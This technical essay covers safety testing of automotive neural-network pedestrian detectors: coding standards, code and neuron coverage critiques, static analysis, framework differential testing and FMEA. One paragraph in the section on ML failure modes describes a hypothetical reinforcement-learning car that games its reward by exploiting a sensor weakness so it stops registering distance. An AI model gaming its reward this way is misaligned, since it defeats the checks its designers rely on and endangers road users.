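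The GPU code is a problem partly because of how ISO 26262 treats programming languages. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium's *ISO 26262 vs. Rust Gap Analysis* lists the topics that a company's coding guidelines must cover, including low complexity, strong typing and the use of language subsets, which are programming languages with their riskier features removed. For C, the usual choice is a rule set called MISRA C. Fraunhofer IISB's *Programming Language* guidelines make it compulsory for the institute's battery-management software because C on its own is too flexible. MISRA C bans the standard functions for requesting memory while a program runs. Programs in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPUs, normally request memory this way, so a detector's GPU code can conflict with such rules even if it detects people well.

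NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Coding Guidelines* now give developers rules for GPU code, but they cover only the features that CUDA adds to ordinary C++, so a team also needs a C++ rule set. A presentation at the GPU-programming workshop IWOCL (2026) gave a low rating for safety suitability to the traditional method of copying data into the GPU's own memory, and a high rating to having the GPU read the computer's main memory directly.

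Limits on code complexity suit a neural network even less well than language rules do. The C function below computes one layer of a network. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum on if it is positive.

```c
void layer(const float *x, const float *w, const float *b,
           float *y, int n_in, int n_out) {
    for (int j = 0; j < n_out; j++) {
        float s = b[j];
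        for (int i = 0; i < n_in; i++) {
            s += w[j * n_in + i] * x[i];
        }
        if (s > 0) {
            y[j] = s;
        } else {
            y[j] = 0;
        }
    }
}
```

The usual measure, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the code. For a function like this, it equals the number of decisions plus one, so two loops and one "if" give a complexity of 4. *Influence of Software Complexity on ISO/IEC* gives 30 as the theoretical limit and reports automotive modules far above it, so this function looks simple. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, it uses a million weights, but its complexity is still 4. Complexity limits are meant to keep code readable and testable, but this measure doesn't count the weights, which nobody can read.

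Apollo's modules were difficult to unit test because they depend heavily on one another's data and control signals. *Enabling unit testing of already-integrated AI software systems* describes how a team had to change the architecture to build versions of the modules that run alone.

### Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage

ISO 26262 names three measures of how thoroughly tests exercise a unit's code. A line from the braking program shows the difference:

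```c
if (time_to_collision < 1.0 && score > 0.5) {
    brake_fully();
}
```

| Measure | What the tests must do | Tests that achieve it here | ASILs at which the 2011 edition highly recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | 0.8 seconds, score 0.9 | A, B |
| Branch coverage | Make every decision come out each way | The same, plus 2.0 seconds, score 0.9 | B, C, D |
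| MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) | Show that each condition can change the decision on its own | The same two, plus 0.8 seconds, score 0.3 | D |

These measures are useful because testers write their tests from the requirements, so if the tests cover every requirement and some code hasn't run, there is a problem. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues, 2015) lists the possible explanations: the testers forgot a requirement, a programmer added a feature nobody asked for, a requirement is too vague, or no input can reach the code. Suppose a programmer left in a branch that switches off braking above 80 km/h, and no requirement mentions it. No test would run that branch, and the coverage report would show this. Nellis and colleagues also caution that full coverage does not ensure that the code does what its designers intended.

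For the network layer, a single input is enough to reach 100% on all three coverage measures. Suppose the layer has two inputs, with values 1 and 2, and two neurons with no added constant. The first neuron has weights 0.5 and 0.25, so its sum is 1.0, which it outputs unchanged. The second has weights −1 and 0.25, so its sum is −0.5 and it outputs zero. Every statement has run, both loops have continued and ended, and the "if" has gone both ways. No decision contains more than one condition, so MC/DC needs no further tests.

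A camera image passing through layers with thousands of neurons will almost certainly do the same. Real frameworks use faster versions of this arithmetic, but Alcon and colleagues point out that once developers have fixed a network's structure and weights, running it consists mainly of matrix multiplications like those in this function. The code that one image doesn't run mostly handles unusual cases, such as a corrupted frame or a scene with nobody in it, and a few more tests would cover it.

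Replacing all of a detector's trained weights with random numbers would make it useless, but the same image would still cover the same lines of code. Coverage also cannot reveal that the tests contain no wheelchair users. When testers of a hand-written program forget a requirement, there is often a line that no test has run. A detector has no lines specifically for wheelchair users, because it processes every image with the same multiplications. Henriksson and colleagues therefore called full branch coverage of a network irrelevant, and other researchers proposed neuron coverage, which counts the neurons a test set activates.

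Coverage is still useful for the code that prepares the images. If that code has one branch for cameras that send red first and another for cameras that send blue first, a coverage report shows whether the tests ran the branch the car uses.

### Static analysis of perception code

Static analysis can find real faults in driving software. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used CodeQL, a tool that searches code for patterns associated with security weaknesses. From the frequent warnings that looked most certain, the team reported four about Apollo and two about Autoware, another open-source driving system. Autoware's developers acknowledged and fixed both of theirs, which were integer overflows, where a number grows too large for its storage and wraps around.

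Camara and colleagues looked at a much larger body of code, most of it from research. They began with the leaderboards of KITTI and nuScenes, two public driving datasets that researchers use to compare 3D object detection systems. Of the 719 models listed in November 2025, 421 had no link to code. Removing duplicates, variants and empty repositories left 178 repositories to analyse with three Python tools: Pylint for errors, Bandit for security issues and Radon for size and maintainability.

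A repository counted as production-ready if it had no critical errors (those that stop the code from running or make it crash) and no high-severity security issues. Only 13 of the 178 repositories (7.3%) met this standard. The median repository had 29 errors of all kinds, and five had none. Those five averaged about 5,000 lines of code, against 23,600 for the rest, so some of them may have had no errors simply because they had less code.

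The five most common security patterns made up almost 80% of all the issues. Two of them are ways of starting a command shell.

| Pattern | Bandit's severity rating | Repositories affected | How it could affect perception, according to Camara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a model file that can also contain instructions | Medium | 144 | A tampered file could make the detector miss obstacles |
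| Catching an error and ignoring it | Low | 69 | The system could go on using faulty sensor data |
| Running text from a file as code | Medium | 106 | A tampered configuration file could disable detection |
| Starting a command shell through a system call | High | 79 | An attacker could alter sensor data before it reaches the detector |
| Starting a command shell through a subprocess call | High | 28 | The same |

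The first pattern comes from PyTorch's standard function for loading a trained model. The function uses a file format that can store instructions as well as numbers, and the computer may run those instructions while opening the file. Research groups often share model files, so a carmaker that downloads one could run a stranger's code just by loading it.

The ignored errors are closer to an everyday driving failure. Consider a Python loop that feeds the detector:

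```python
while driving:
    try:
        frame = camera.read()
    except Exception:
        pass
    detect(frame)
```

Suppose a driving program stores each camera image in a variable called "frame" and ignores camera errors. If the camera fails after the first image, "frame" keeps its old value. The detector then keeps searching the same picture, and a person who steps into the road never appears in it. A static analysis tool can find this pattern in seconds, and the fix is to make the program report the error and stop using the old image. Camara and colleagues give similar examples, including a failed lidar reading, but they argue only that such failures could happen and did not observe one in a vehicle.

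Their pass mark excludes only high-severity issues. Bandit rates unsafe model loading as medium and ignored errors as low, so a repository could contain both and still be classed as production-ready. Other warnings are probably harmless. Bandit reported 28 possible hard-coded passwords that were the words "train" or "predicted", which in ML code are far more likely to name a data split and an output. The number of warnings is therefore a poor guide to the danger. The repositories are also not the software in cars. Companies may start from such code, but Camara and colleagues note that they often have to rewrite it from scratch.

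### Differences between the training and in-car frameworks

Developers usually train a network in one software framework and run it in another. Apollo uses PaddleInference in the car and Autoware uses TensorRT, both designed to run networks quickly on limited hardware. A network's outputs may differ between the training framework and the one in the car, even when the trained weights are identical.

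*Scalpel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses differential testing to look for such differences, giving two programs the same input and comparing the results. The two frameworks should agree on the boxes for an image, so nobody has to know which boxes are correct. Agreement thus partly replaces the missing specification, and a tool can check it automatically.

The Scalpel tool generates neural networks to use as tests. Earlier tools built networks from single operations, and most of the results would not run in a driving system, which may need to combine camera and lidar data or produce several outputs at once. Scalpel instead takes larger components from the networks already in Apollo and Autoware, replaces an operation inside them, and assembles them into a new network. It then runs that network on recorded driving data in both the training framework and the in-car framework. Components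 and operations that have exposed bugs get a higher score, so the tool tends to choose them again.

Scalpel found 16 crashes in Apollo, 10 of which developers confirmed, and 21 bugs in which the frameworks disagreed or produced a NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero). In Autoware, it found nine crashes and 16 disagreement or NaN bugs. The crashes had causes such as limited memory, missing functions and faulty optimisation. The disagreements came from loss of precision, randomness and differences in how the frameworks implemented an operation.

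A disagreement between the training framework and the car's software may be harder to notice than a crash. If a pedestrian scores 0.503 in the training framework and 0.498 in the car, and the braking program drops boxes below 0.5, developers will see a detection in their tests that the car never makes. A NaN can also go unnoticed. Computers treat the comparison "NaN is greater than zero" as false, so the layer function above would replace a NaN with zero and continue running. Code coverage would not change in either case.

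Scalpel's networks were generated for testing, so the 37 Apollo bugs do not measure how often Apollo's own detectors go wrong. The method also cannot detect faults that the frameworks share. If a detector has learned from bad labels to ignore wheelchair users, it will ignore them in both frameworks, and the comparison will show no difference.

### Whether cleaner code means fewer missed pedestrians

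None of these studies tested whether cleaner code goes with fewer perception failures. Camara and colleagues could have made a first attempt, because every repository they studied came from a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. Instead, they compared error counts with popularity on GitHub and found no correlation. They based their conclusion that leaderboard performance does not reflect production readiness on how few of the ranked models passed their criteria. Repositories that automatically build or test each change had better maintainability scores, but those scores are themselves calculated from the code.

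Even a correlation between cleaner code and accuracy would be hard to interpret, because a larger or more experienced team might write cleaner code and also train better models. A more direct test would be to repair everything the tools report in one detector and compare its miss rate before and after. Loading the same weights from a safer file format protects the car better against tampering but does not change the weights, so the detector would miss the same pedestrians. Repairing an ignored camera error makes no difference until a camera fails, so the test would have to include camera failures. Framework bugs are the most likely to affect ordinary images, and researchers could measure that effect by running one trained pedestrian detector on the same labelled images before and after each fix.

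## Neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage

Code coverage is a poor measure of how well tests exercise a neural network, because one image runs nearly all of the network's code. In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed counting the neurons that tests activate instead of the lines of code they run. They introduced the idea with DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which several networks disagree, and used it on networks including Dave, which steers a car from camera images. Testers can compute neuron coverage for any network whose internals they can read. However, researchers have since found that for most versions of the measure, test sets with higher coverage do not expose more failures.

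### Counting active neurons

Each neuron outputs a number when the network processes an image. Pei and colleagues treat a neuron as activated if that number exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

NC(*T*, *t*) = |{*n* : *f*(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*}| ÷ |*N*|,

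where *T* is the test set, *t* the threshold, *f*(*n*, *x*) the output of neuron *n* for input *x*, and |*N*| the number of neurons.

Suppose a network has four neurons and testers give it two images, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Neuron | Adult walking in daylight | Wheelchair user at dusk | Activated by either? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
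| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Yes |

The first image activates neurons 1 and 4, so coverage starts at 50%. The second adds neuron 2 and raises it to 75%. If the testers lower the threshold to 0.25, neuron 3 also counts and coverage reaches 100% without a new test. The formula also doesn't include the network's answer, so the second image adds 25 percentage points whether the network finds the wheelchair user or misses them.

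A few images can usually activate most of a network's neurons, so researchers soon proposed stricter criteria. Ma and colleagues published the first three criteria in the table below in 2018, and the other two followed in 2019. The scores are calculated from the same two images and assume that all four neurons are in one layer and that their outputs ranged from 0 to 1 during training.

| Criterion | What it counts | Score for the two images |
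|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | Sections reached, after dividing each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections | 8 of 16 with *k* = 4, or 50% |
| Boundary | Outputs below or above each neuron's training range | 0 of 8, or 0% |
| Top-k | Neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer | 1 of 4 with *k* = 1, or 25% |
| Sign-sign, modelled on MC/DC | Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers where a change of sign in the first independently changes the sign of the second | Needs a second layer |
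| Surprise | Sections reached on a scale of how far the network's activity departs from its activity on training data | Needs the training data |

Strong neuron activation coverage is a variant of boundary coverage that counts only outputs above the training range. Surprise coverage has two versions. One estimates how unlikely the neurons' outputs would be for a training example of the predicted class. The other uses the distance to the nearest training examples and works only for classification networks.

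The same two images score anywhere from 0% to 100% coverage depending on the criterion and the threshold, so a coverage figure cannot be interpreted without knowing the criterion and its settings. A criterion could still be useful if test sets that score higher on it find more failures.

### Comparing test sets of equal size

The early evidence for neuron coverage came mostly from adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers added such images to a test set, saw coverage rise, and concluded that coverage tracks the ability to expose errors. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the test set had also doubled in size. They took 5,000 ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured a k-multisection coverage of 58.53% on the ResNet-20 network. Adding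 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

They therefore compared only test sets of the same size. They used nine combinations of network and dataset. Two were for driving and paired the networks Dave and Chauffeur with a driving dataset from the online school Udacity. For each combination and each way of altering images, they assembled 500 test sets with different proportions of ordinary and altered images. They then calculated how a test set's coverage correlated with its share of altered images and, separately, with the share of inputs the network got wrong. A correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together, 0 means that they have no consistent relation, and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises.

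K-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation (0.4 or more) with the share of altered images in only one of the 29 combinations of network, dataset and alteration, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best of the five criteria that count neurons or their sections, but its correlation reached 0.4 in only five combinations.

The driving networks gave the most extreme results. One alteration blocked parts of the image, as dirt on a camera would, and the other changed the lighting. The table shows the correlation between coverage and the share of wrong answers in test sets of 1,000 images.

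| Network and test images | Neuron coverage | Top-k | k-multisection | Boundary | Surprise (likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave, some images partly blocked | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Dave, some with changed lighting | −0.86 | −0.87 | −0.43 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| Dave, ordinary images only | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Chauffeur, some images partly blocked | 0.28 | −0.87 | −0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
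| Chauffeur, some with changed lighting | −0.06 | −0.95 | −0.96 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Chauffeur, ordinary images only | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

On Chauffeur, the test sets with the highest top-k coverage exposed the fewest errors. Surprise coverage did much better, at least on altered images. On ordinary images, none of the criteria correlated usefully with errors for either network, and the other seven combinations were similar. Of 61 correlations on ordinary images, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were positive but weak, and three were negative. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors on ordinary images, which left the test sets with nearly equal error rates. The result is therefore weaker evidence against coverage than the negative correlations on altered images.

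Sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute that it was tried in only one experiment, with 200 test sets of 1,000 images, the VGG-16 network, the CIFAR-10 dataset and one method of making adversarial images. Coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial images, which does not measure how many faults the tests found. Still, the result suggests that modelling neuron coverage on MC/DC, the most demanding of the code coverage measures in ISO 26262, does not make it a good replacement for code coverage.

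In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests by adding a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage to an existing method for making adversarial images. According to Yang and colleagues, the extra term made the method worse at fooling the network. The experiment also showed that raising coverage can produce less natural images. That would matter for a carmaker, because a detector's mistakes on images no camera would take are a poor guide to its mistakes on the road.

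### Counting faults instead of wrong answers

Chen and colleagues counted every wrong answer separately. But a detector may miss 200 wheelchair users because of one gap in its training data, and a test set that exposes this gap 200 times is less useful than one that exposes 20 different problems.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tried to count the faults in neural networks. They described each image that a network had misclassified by 512 visual features, its true class and the class the network had chosen. They then used an algorithm to cluster similar images and counted each cluster as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network.

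To check whether the clusters were realistic, the researchers retrained two networks on 85% of the images from one cluster. Both networks had originally misclassified every image in the clusters. After retraining, the first correctly classified about 67% of the remaining images in that cluster and 28% of those in other clusters, while the second managed 69% and 30%. The clusters therefore partly reflect why the networks fail, but the improvement on other clusters shows that they do not represent fully separate faults.

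The main experiment used six combinations of network and dataset, with images of handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and everyday objects. For each combination, the team drew 60 random test sets of unaltered images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They then correlated the number of faults found with coverage under each of seven criteria, for a total of 210 configurations. They concluded that coverage does not correlate with faults.

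A few of the configurations gave significant correlations, but chance alone would produce about ten in 210 at the usual 5% level, and some of the correlations contradicted each other. For LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, the correlation between boundary coverage and faults was −0.30 in test sets of 100 images and +0.32 in test sets of 200, so testers could not rely on it.

All six networks classify small images of single objects, which is far simpler than finding several people in a street. A driving network might behave differently. But the criteria performed poorly even on tasks where researchers could examine thousands of labelled errors, so anyone who wants to rely on them for a pedestrian detector should have to provide evidence that they work for it.

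### Retraining with the tests that coverage selects

Yang and colleagues replicated a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues to measure whether tests chosen for coverage help developers improve a network. They used DeepHunter, which makes new test images by altering existing ones, such as by rotating, blurring or brightening them. The tool can keep the images that activate new parts of the network, on the assumption that these are the most valuable.

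For each network, the team collected two groups of altered images that the network had misclassified, one that increased coverage and one that did not. They retrained the network with each group and compared the results on 11 measures, including how often it misclassified adversarial images. The first group should have produced better networks if coverage identifies better tests, but no measure showed a statistically significant improvement (*p*-values from 0.079 to 0.487). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if coverage made no difference, and researchers usually require one below 0.05. The lowest values are consistent with a small benefit that the experiment could not confirm.

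This design comes close to measuring effectiveness directly, because it compares networks developed with and without coverage guidance. The networks classified digits, house numbers, small photographs and satellite images, so the experiment would need to be repeated on road scenes. A carmaker could do that fairly cheaply by retraining one detector with images that raised coverage and another with the same number of images that did not, then comparing their miss rates on unaltered pictures of pedestrians.

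DeepHunter's altered images did reveal problems that other methods missed. Methods that use the network's gradients, meaning how its error changes with each pixel, exposed significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter did. But retraining a network on images from the gradient methods did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell. Rotating and brightening images may therefore be worthwhile even if coverage is a poor way to choose among the results. However, retraining on either kind of image made the networks less accurate on unaltered ones.

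### A criterion without thresholds

One response to these results was to design a better criterion. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which uses no thresholds or sections. For each layer, it measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, then adds up the results for all the layers. They listed eight requirements for a good criterion, and only NLC met them all.

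Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that a coverage measure based on variance fails a basic requirement that adding a test should never lower coverage. Suppose two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 100. If two more tests give +5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, even though the test suite still includes the first two tests.

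Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, which makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the testers start with +5 and −5, the score is 25 and rises to 62.5 when they add +10 and −10. If they run the same four tests but start with +10 and −10, the score reaches 100 and stays there. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. In every network Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total.

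They also disputed how Yuan and colleagues had tested NLC. Part of that evaluation assumed that an ordinary test set must be better than a set of slightly altered images that the network still classifies correctly. In a check with 101 mutants (networks with deliberately introduced faults), the ordinary images detected 44 and the altered ones 46. This casts doubt on the assumed ranking, though a difference of two mutants does not prove that the altered images are better. Kim and another author of the review had introduced surprise coverage in 2019, so they were criticising a rival to their own method. However, anyone can check the arithmetic of the +10 and +5 example, which does not depend on which criterion one prefers.

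### Why the analogy with code fails

An unexecuted line of code may hide a bug, and a reviewer can look for it by comparing the line with the requirements. A reviewer can't check an inactive neuron this way because no requirement specifies what an individual neuron should do. The neuron might be inactive because the tests are incomplete, because it does little in the trained network, or because the threshold for counting it as active is too high. Even if testers find an image that activates it, they have not necessarily tested anything relevant to pedestrian safety.

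Code coverage also depends on the idea that inputs which follow the same path tend to succeed or fail together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that adversarial images break this assumption in networks, since a tiny change can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Two neurons are enough to show how. Suppose a network reports a person when the output of neuron 1 is greater than that of neuron 2:

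| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neurons above 0.5 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking | 0.9 | 0.6 | Both | Person (correct) |
| Wheelchair user | 0.6 | 0.9 | Both | No person (wrong) |

The first image brings neuron coverage to 100%. The second can't increase it further, so a tool that keeps only images that increase coverage would discard the second image, even though it reveals the failure. The network uses the same neurons for the right answer and the wrong one, but they respond with different strengths. k-multisection coverage would detect this difference because the neuron outputs fall into different sections. But it would count thousands of other output changes equally, even though they don't affect the answer, and nobody knows in advance which sections matter.

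Code coverage, like neuron coverage, is not a strong predictor of fault detection. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found only a low to moderate correlation when they compared test suites of equal size. Code coverage is still useful to conventional testers because a report identifies specific lines they have not tested, a practical benefit that neuron coverage lacks.

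### Coverage as a measure of diversity

Defenders of neuron coverage can argue that it is meant to show whether tests are diverse, not to count faults, and that a diverse test set is worth having even if it exposes no failures today. Kim and colleagues partly agree. They stress that coverage is different from fault detection, and that a good test set needs ordinary cases as well as difficult ones. A set of only the hardest images might find many failures while leaving most everyday situations untested.

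If neuron coverage measured the diversity of a test set, it should correlate with other measures of diversity. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that it did not correlate with geometric diversity, which they calculate from the images without running the network under test. A separate network turns each image into a list of features, which can be pictured as an arrow. Geometric diversity is the determinant of *VV*ᵀ, where each row of the matrix *V* holds the features of one image. It equals the squared volume that the arrows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the result is 1. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which point in more similar directions, it is 0.36. When the team put more classes of object into test sets of a fixed size, geometric diversity rose steadily, as a measure of diversity should.

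An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although they used it to make a different argument. They picked 100 images at random from the CIFAR-10 test set, made noisy copies until they had 10,000, and compared the neuron activity these produced with that produced by the original 10,000 images. The two patterns were almost the same. When they chose all 100 images from one cluster of similar images, the difference was about 190 times as large. They concluded that a small set of images can be diverse in the neuron activity it produces. This is a concern for testing cars, because measures based on neuron activity may barely distinguish 10,000 photographs from 100 photographs with added noise, and 100 photographs of pedestrians may well include no wheelchair users.

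Surprise coverage is a better candidate to replace code coverage, because it compares the tests with the training data. Its correlations of 0.69 to 0.97 on the altered driving images suggest that testers can use it to detect scenes unlike those the network learned from, such as ones with changed light or a blocked camera, which could help with distribution shift. But the result depends heavily on the upper limit beyond which testers discard an image as irrelevant, and no guidance exists for setting that limit. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of the images, a correlation of 0.91 on handwritten digits fell to 0.08, and most of the other correlations they checked became negative.

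Geometric diversity correlated with the number of faults, though not strongly. For four of the six combinations of network and dataset, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.39 at every test set size. The team used the same feature-extracting network to measure diversity and to define faults, which could have created some of this correlation. They checked for one form of this problem and did not find it. When they had earlier counted wrong answers instead of clusters, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the count, so the advantage of diversity depends on accepting their definition of a fault.

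### Choosing tests by uncertainty

A carmaker's vehicles record far more images than people can label. Testers could give up on measuring completeness and simply try to label the images most likely to reveal an error. DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues published in 2020, ranks images by how undecided the network is. If the network assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the possible classes, the score is

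1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

Suppose a network classifies an object as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a pole. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of about 0.04, while probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give about 0.66, so the second image goes to the annotators first. Calculating the score requires no labels or access to individual neurons.

This ranking works only to the extent that the network is less confident when it is wrong. A detector taught by bad labels to treat wheelchair users as background may be 98% sure that nobody is there, which would put the image near the bottom of the list. Under distribution shift, the network may be just as confident about scenes it has never learned to interpret. For this reason, Aghababaeyan and colleagues rejected measures that depend on the output of the network being tested. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect in surprise coverage,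 which uses the predicted class. It performed worse on the datasets where the networks were less accurate.

Testers can reduce the risk by also labelling a random sample of the confident images. This sample gives them an unbiased estimate of the error rate, which the uncertain images cannot provide because testers chose them for being difficult.

### Covering driving situations

Testers can also measure coverage of road conditions instead of neurons. Salay and Czarnecki proposed counting the training images for each combination of conditions, and the same check works for test images. A gap then shows testers what to add, as it does in code coverage but not in neuron coverage. If there are no images of half-hidden wheelchair users at dusk, for example, testers know to record some.

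The number of combinations grows quickly, so testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions. With three levels of light, four degrees of concealment and five kinds of pedestrian, there are 60 full combinations but only 47 pairs. Twenty well-chosen images can achieve 100% pair coverage while leaving out 40 of the full combinations. They would include a wheelchair user at dusk, a half-hidden wheelchair user, and a half-hidden person at dusk, but might not include a half-hidden wheelchair user at dusk.

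A simple list also leaves out how the people and objects in a scene relate to each other. A pedestrian beside a parked van and one behind it could fall under the same entry, though only the one behind it is likely to step out unseen. Testers can record these relations as a graph, with a point for each road user or object and a line for each relation, and then count the different graphs in their test set. Graphs capture more of the situation than a list but produce many more kinds of scene to cover, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

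Software can also learn the conditions from images instead of relying on a written list. Input distribution coverage, which Dola and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses images into a small number of learned features and counts the combinations that the tests include. Kim and colleagues describe its correlation with fault detection as strong. The drawback for a safety case is that engineers may not be able to name what a learned feature represents, which makes it harder to request new recordings that would fill a gap in coverage.

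Situation coverage does not show that the detector works in the situations covered. If a test set includes ten half-hidden wheelchair users at dusk, coverage is the same whether the detector finds all of them or none. Testers therefore need to report the miss rate for each situation alongside the number of images. Even if the detector finds all ten, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its true miss rate is about 26%, so a situation that matters for safety needs far more than one image to count as tested.

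## Failure analysis of a perception component: FMEA and its adaptations

Testers who report a miss rate for each driving situation still have to decide which situations to include and which misses are dangerous. For conventional parts, carmakers decide this using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers ask how each part of a design could fail and trace the consequences up to the vehicle. According to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the US military developed the method in 1949, Ford adapted it for cars, and an industry group consolidated the automotive version in 1993. The German car industry association VDA (2025) still includes it in its guide to risk analysis. ISO 26262 requires such analyses, so a team that puts a neural network in a car has to work out what to enter for it in the FMEA table.

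### A heater and a detector in the same table

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) divides an FMEA into four stages. Engineers identify the failure modes, establish the causes and effects of each, rank them by risk, and take action on the worst. A common way to rank them is to rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings:

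risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

The result ranges from 1 to 125. A detection rating of 1 means that some check will almost certainly detect the failure before it causes harm, and 5 means that nothing will.

Suppose the example car has a small heater that keeps the windscreen clear in front of the camera. The ratings here are invented.

| | Heater | Pedestrian detector |
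|---|---|---|
| Function | Keep the glass clear | Return a box around every person |
| Failure mode | Stays cold | Returns no box for a person |
| Effect | Fogged images, so the car may not brake | The car may not brake |
| Severity | 5 | 5 |
| Cause | Broken wire | A code bug, wrong labels, missing data and others |
| Occurrence | 2, from repair records | ? |
| Detection | 2, because a sensor notices that no current flows | ? |

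The heater scores 20. If a tougher wire lowers the occurrence rating to 1, the score falls to 10, and the team can decide whether the wire is worth its price.

FMEA is hard to apply to the detector even before the rating step. The method starts with a system's parts and works up. The heater has a wire, a switch and a heating film, and an engineer can name the job of each. The detector's parts are layers and neurons, but nobody can say what a particular neuron is for, and after retraining a different neuron may do the same work. Engineers therefore have to treat the whole network as one part and list the ways its output can go wrong: no box, a box where nobody stands, a box in the wrong place, a misleading score, or a box that comes too late. This list is useful, but it doesn't show which people the detector misses.

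The occurrence rating requires a failure rate, which for a detector depends on where the car is driven. Suppose someone steps out in front of the car once every 10,000 km, and the detector fails to detect that person in time in 1 of every 1,000 encounters by day and 1 of every 50 at dusk. In a town where 5% of these encounters happen at dusk, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195 per encounter, or one dangerous miss in about 5.1 million km. In a town where 30% happen at dusk, the same detector's rate is 0.0067, or one dangerous miss in about 1.5 million km. A heater also fails more often in some climates, but repair records from earlier cars already reflect that, and a new detector has no such records.

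The severity of a missed detection also varies, since one that may do no harm at 80 metres may kill someone at 15 metres. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* describes the general problem that, for a driverless vehicle, it is hard to find a complete or even representative set of scenes in which to investigate the effects of a failure.

### Whether ML has failure modes of its own

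In 2017 Salay and colleagues argued that failure analysis of an ML component is no different from failure analysis of a program. They accepted that ML has its own faults, in the training set, the learning algorithm or the network structure. But they argued that these faults can only raise the component's error rate, making it give wrong outputs for some inputs, and that most ordinary software failures are also wrong outputs for some inputs.

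They reasoned similarly about the more unusual hazards of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. A car penalised for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers the distance. No programmer would write that behaviour, but it comes from a fault in the reward function, and ISO 26262 already tells engineers to trace hazards to faults.

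Skoglund and colleagues' study of a battery estimator supports this view. They treated the network as a sensor and used the failure modes that ISO 26262 lists for sensors: out-of-range readings, a constant offset, readings stuck at a plausible value, and oscillating readings. They counted poor or outdated training data as contributing to these failure modes and added no new ones.

However, that list is already more detailed than "wrong output". A stuck reading and an oscillating reading can have the same average error, but engineers list them separately because different checks catch them. The opposing view is that perception errors need the same detail, with separate treatment for confident errors, errors concentrated in one group of people or one set of conditions, and errors that last over many images, because these defeat different safeguards. Similarly, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner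 (2026) distinguish poor generalisation, poor plausibility and poor robustness as limitations of driving networks.

An FMEA with a single row for missed pedestrians would have to give every miss the same detection rating, even though some misses are easier to catch than others. Suppose the detector finds a wheelchair user at dusk but gives the box a confidence score of 0.45. The braking program drops the box because its threshold is 0.5, but engineers could make the car slow down for anything above 0.3. If the score were 0.02, that safeguard would not help, and the car would need another source of information, such as radar. Both misses have a severity of 5, but the detection rating might be 2 for the first and 5 for the second.

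Redundancy does not protect against concentrated errors, because two detectors trained without examples of wheelchair users may both miss the same person. Conventional systems have the same problem when two parts share a power supply, and the VDA guide has a separate method for it, common cause analysis. To use that method here, engineers must know that both detectors' training data lack the same kind of example, and a row for "missed pedestrian" would not include that information.

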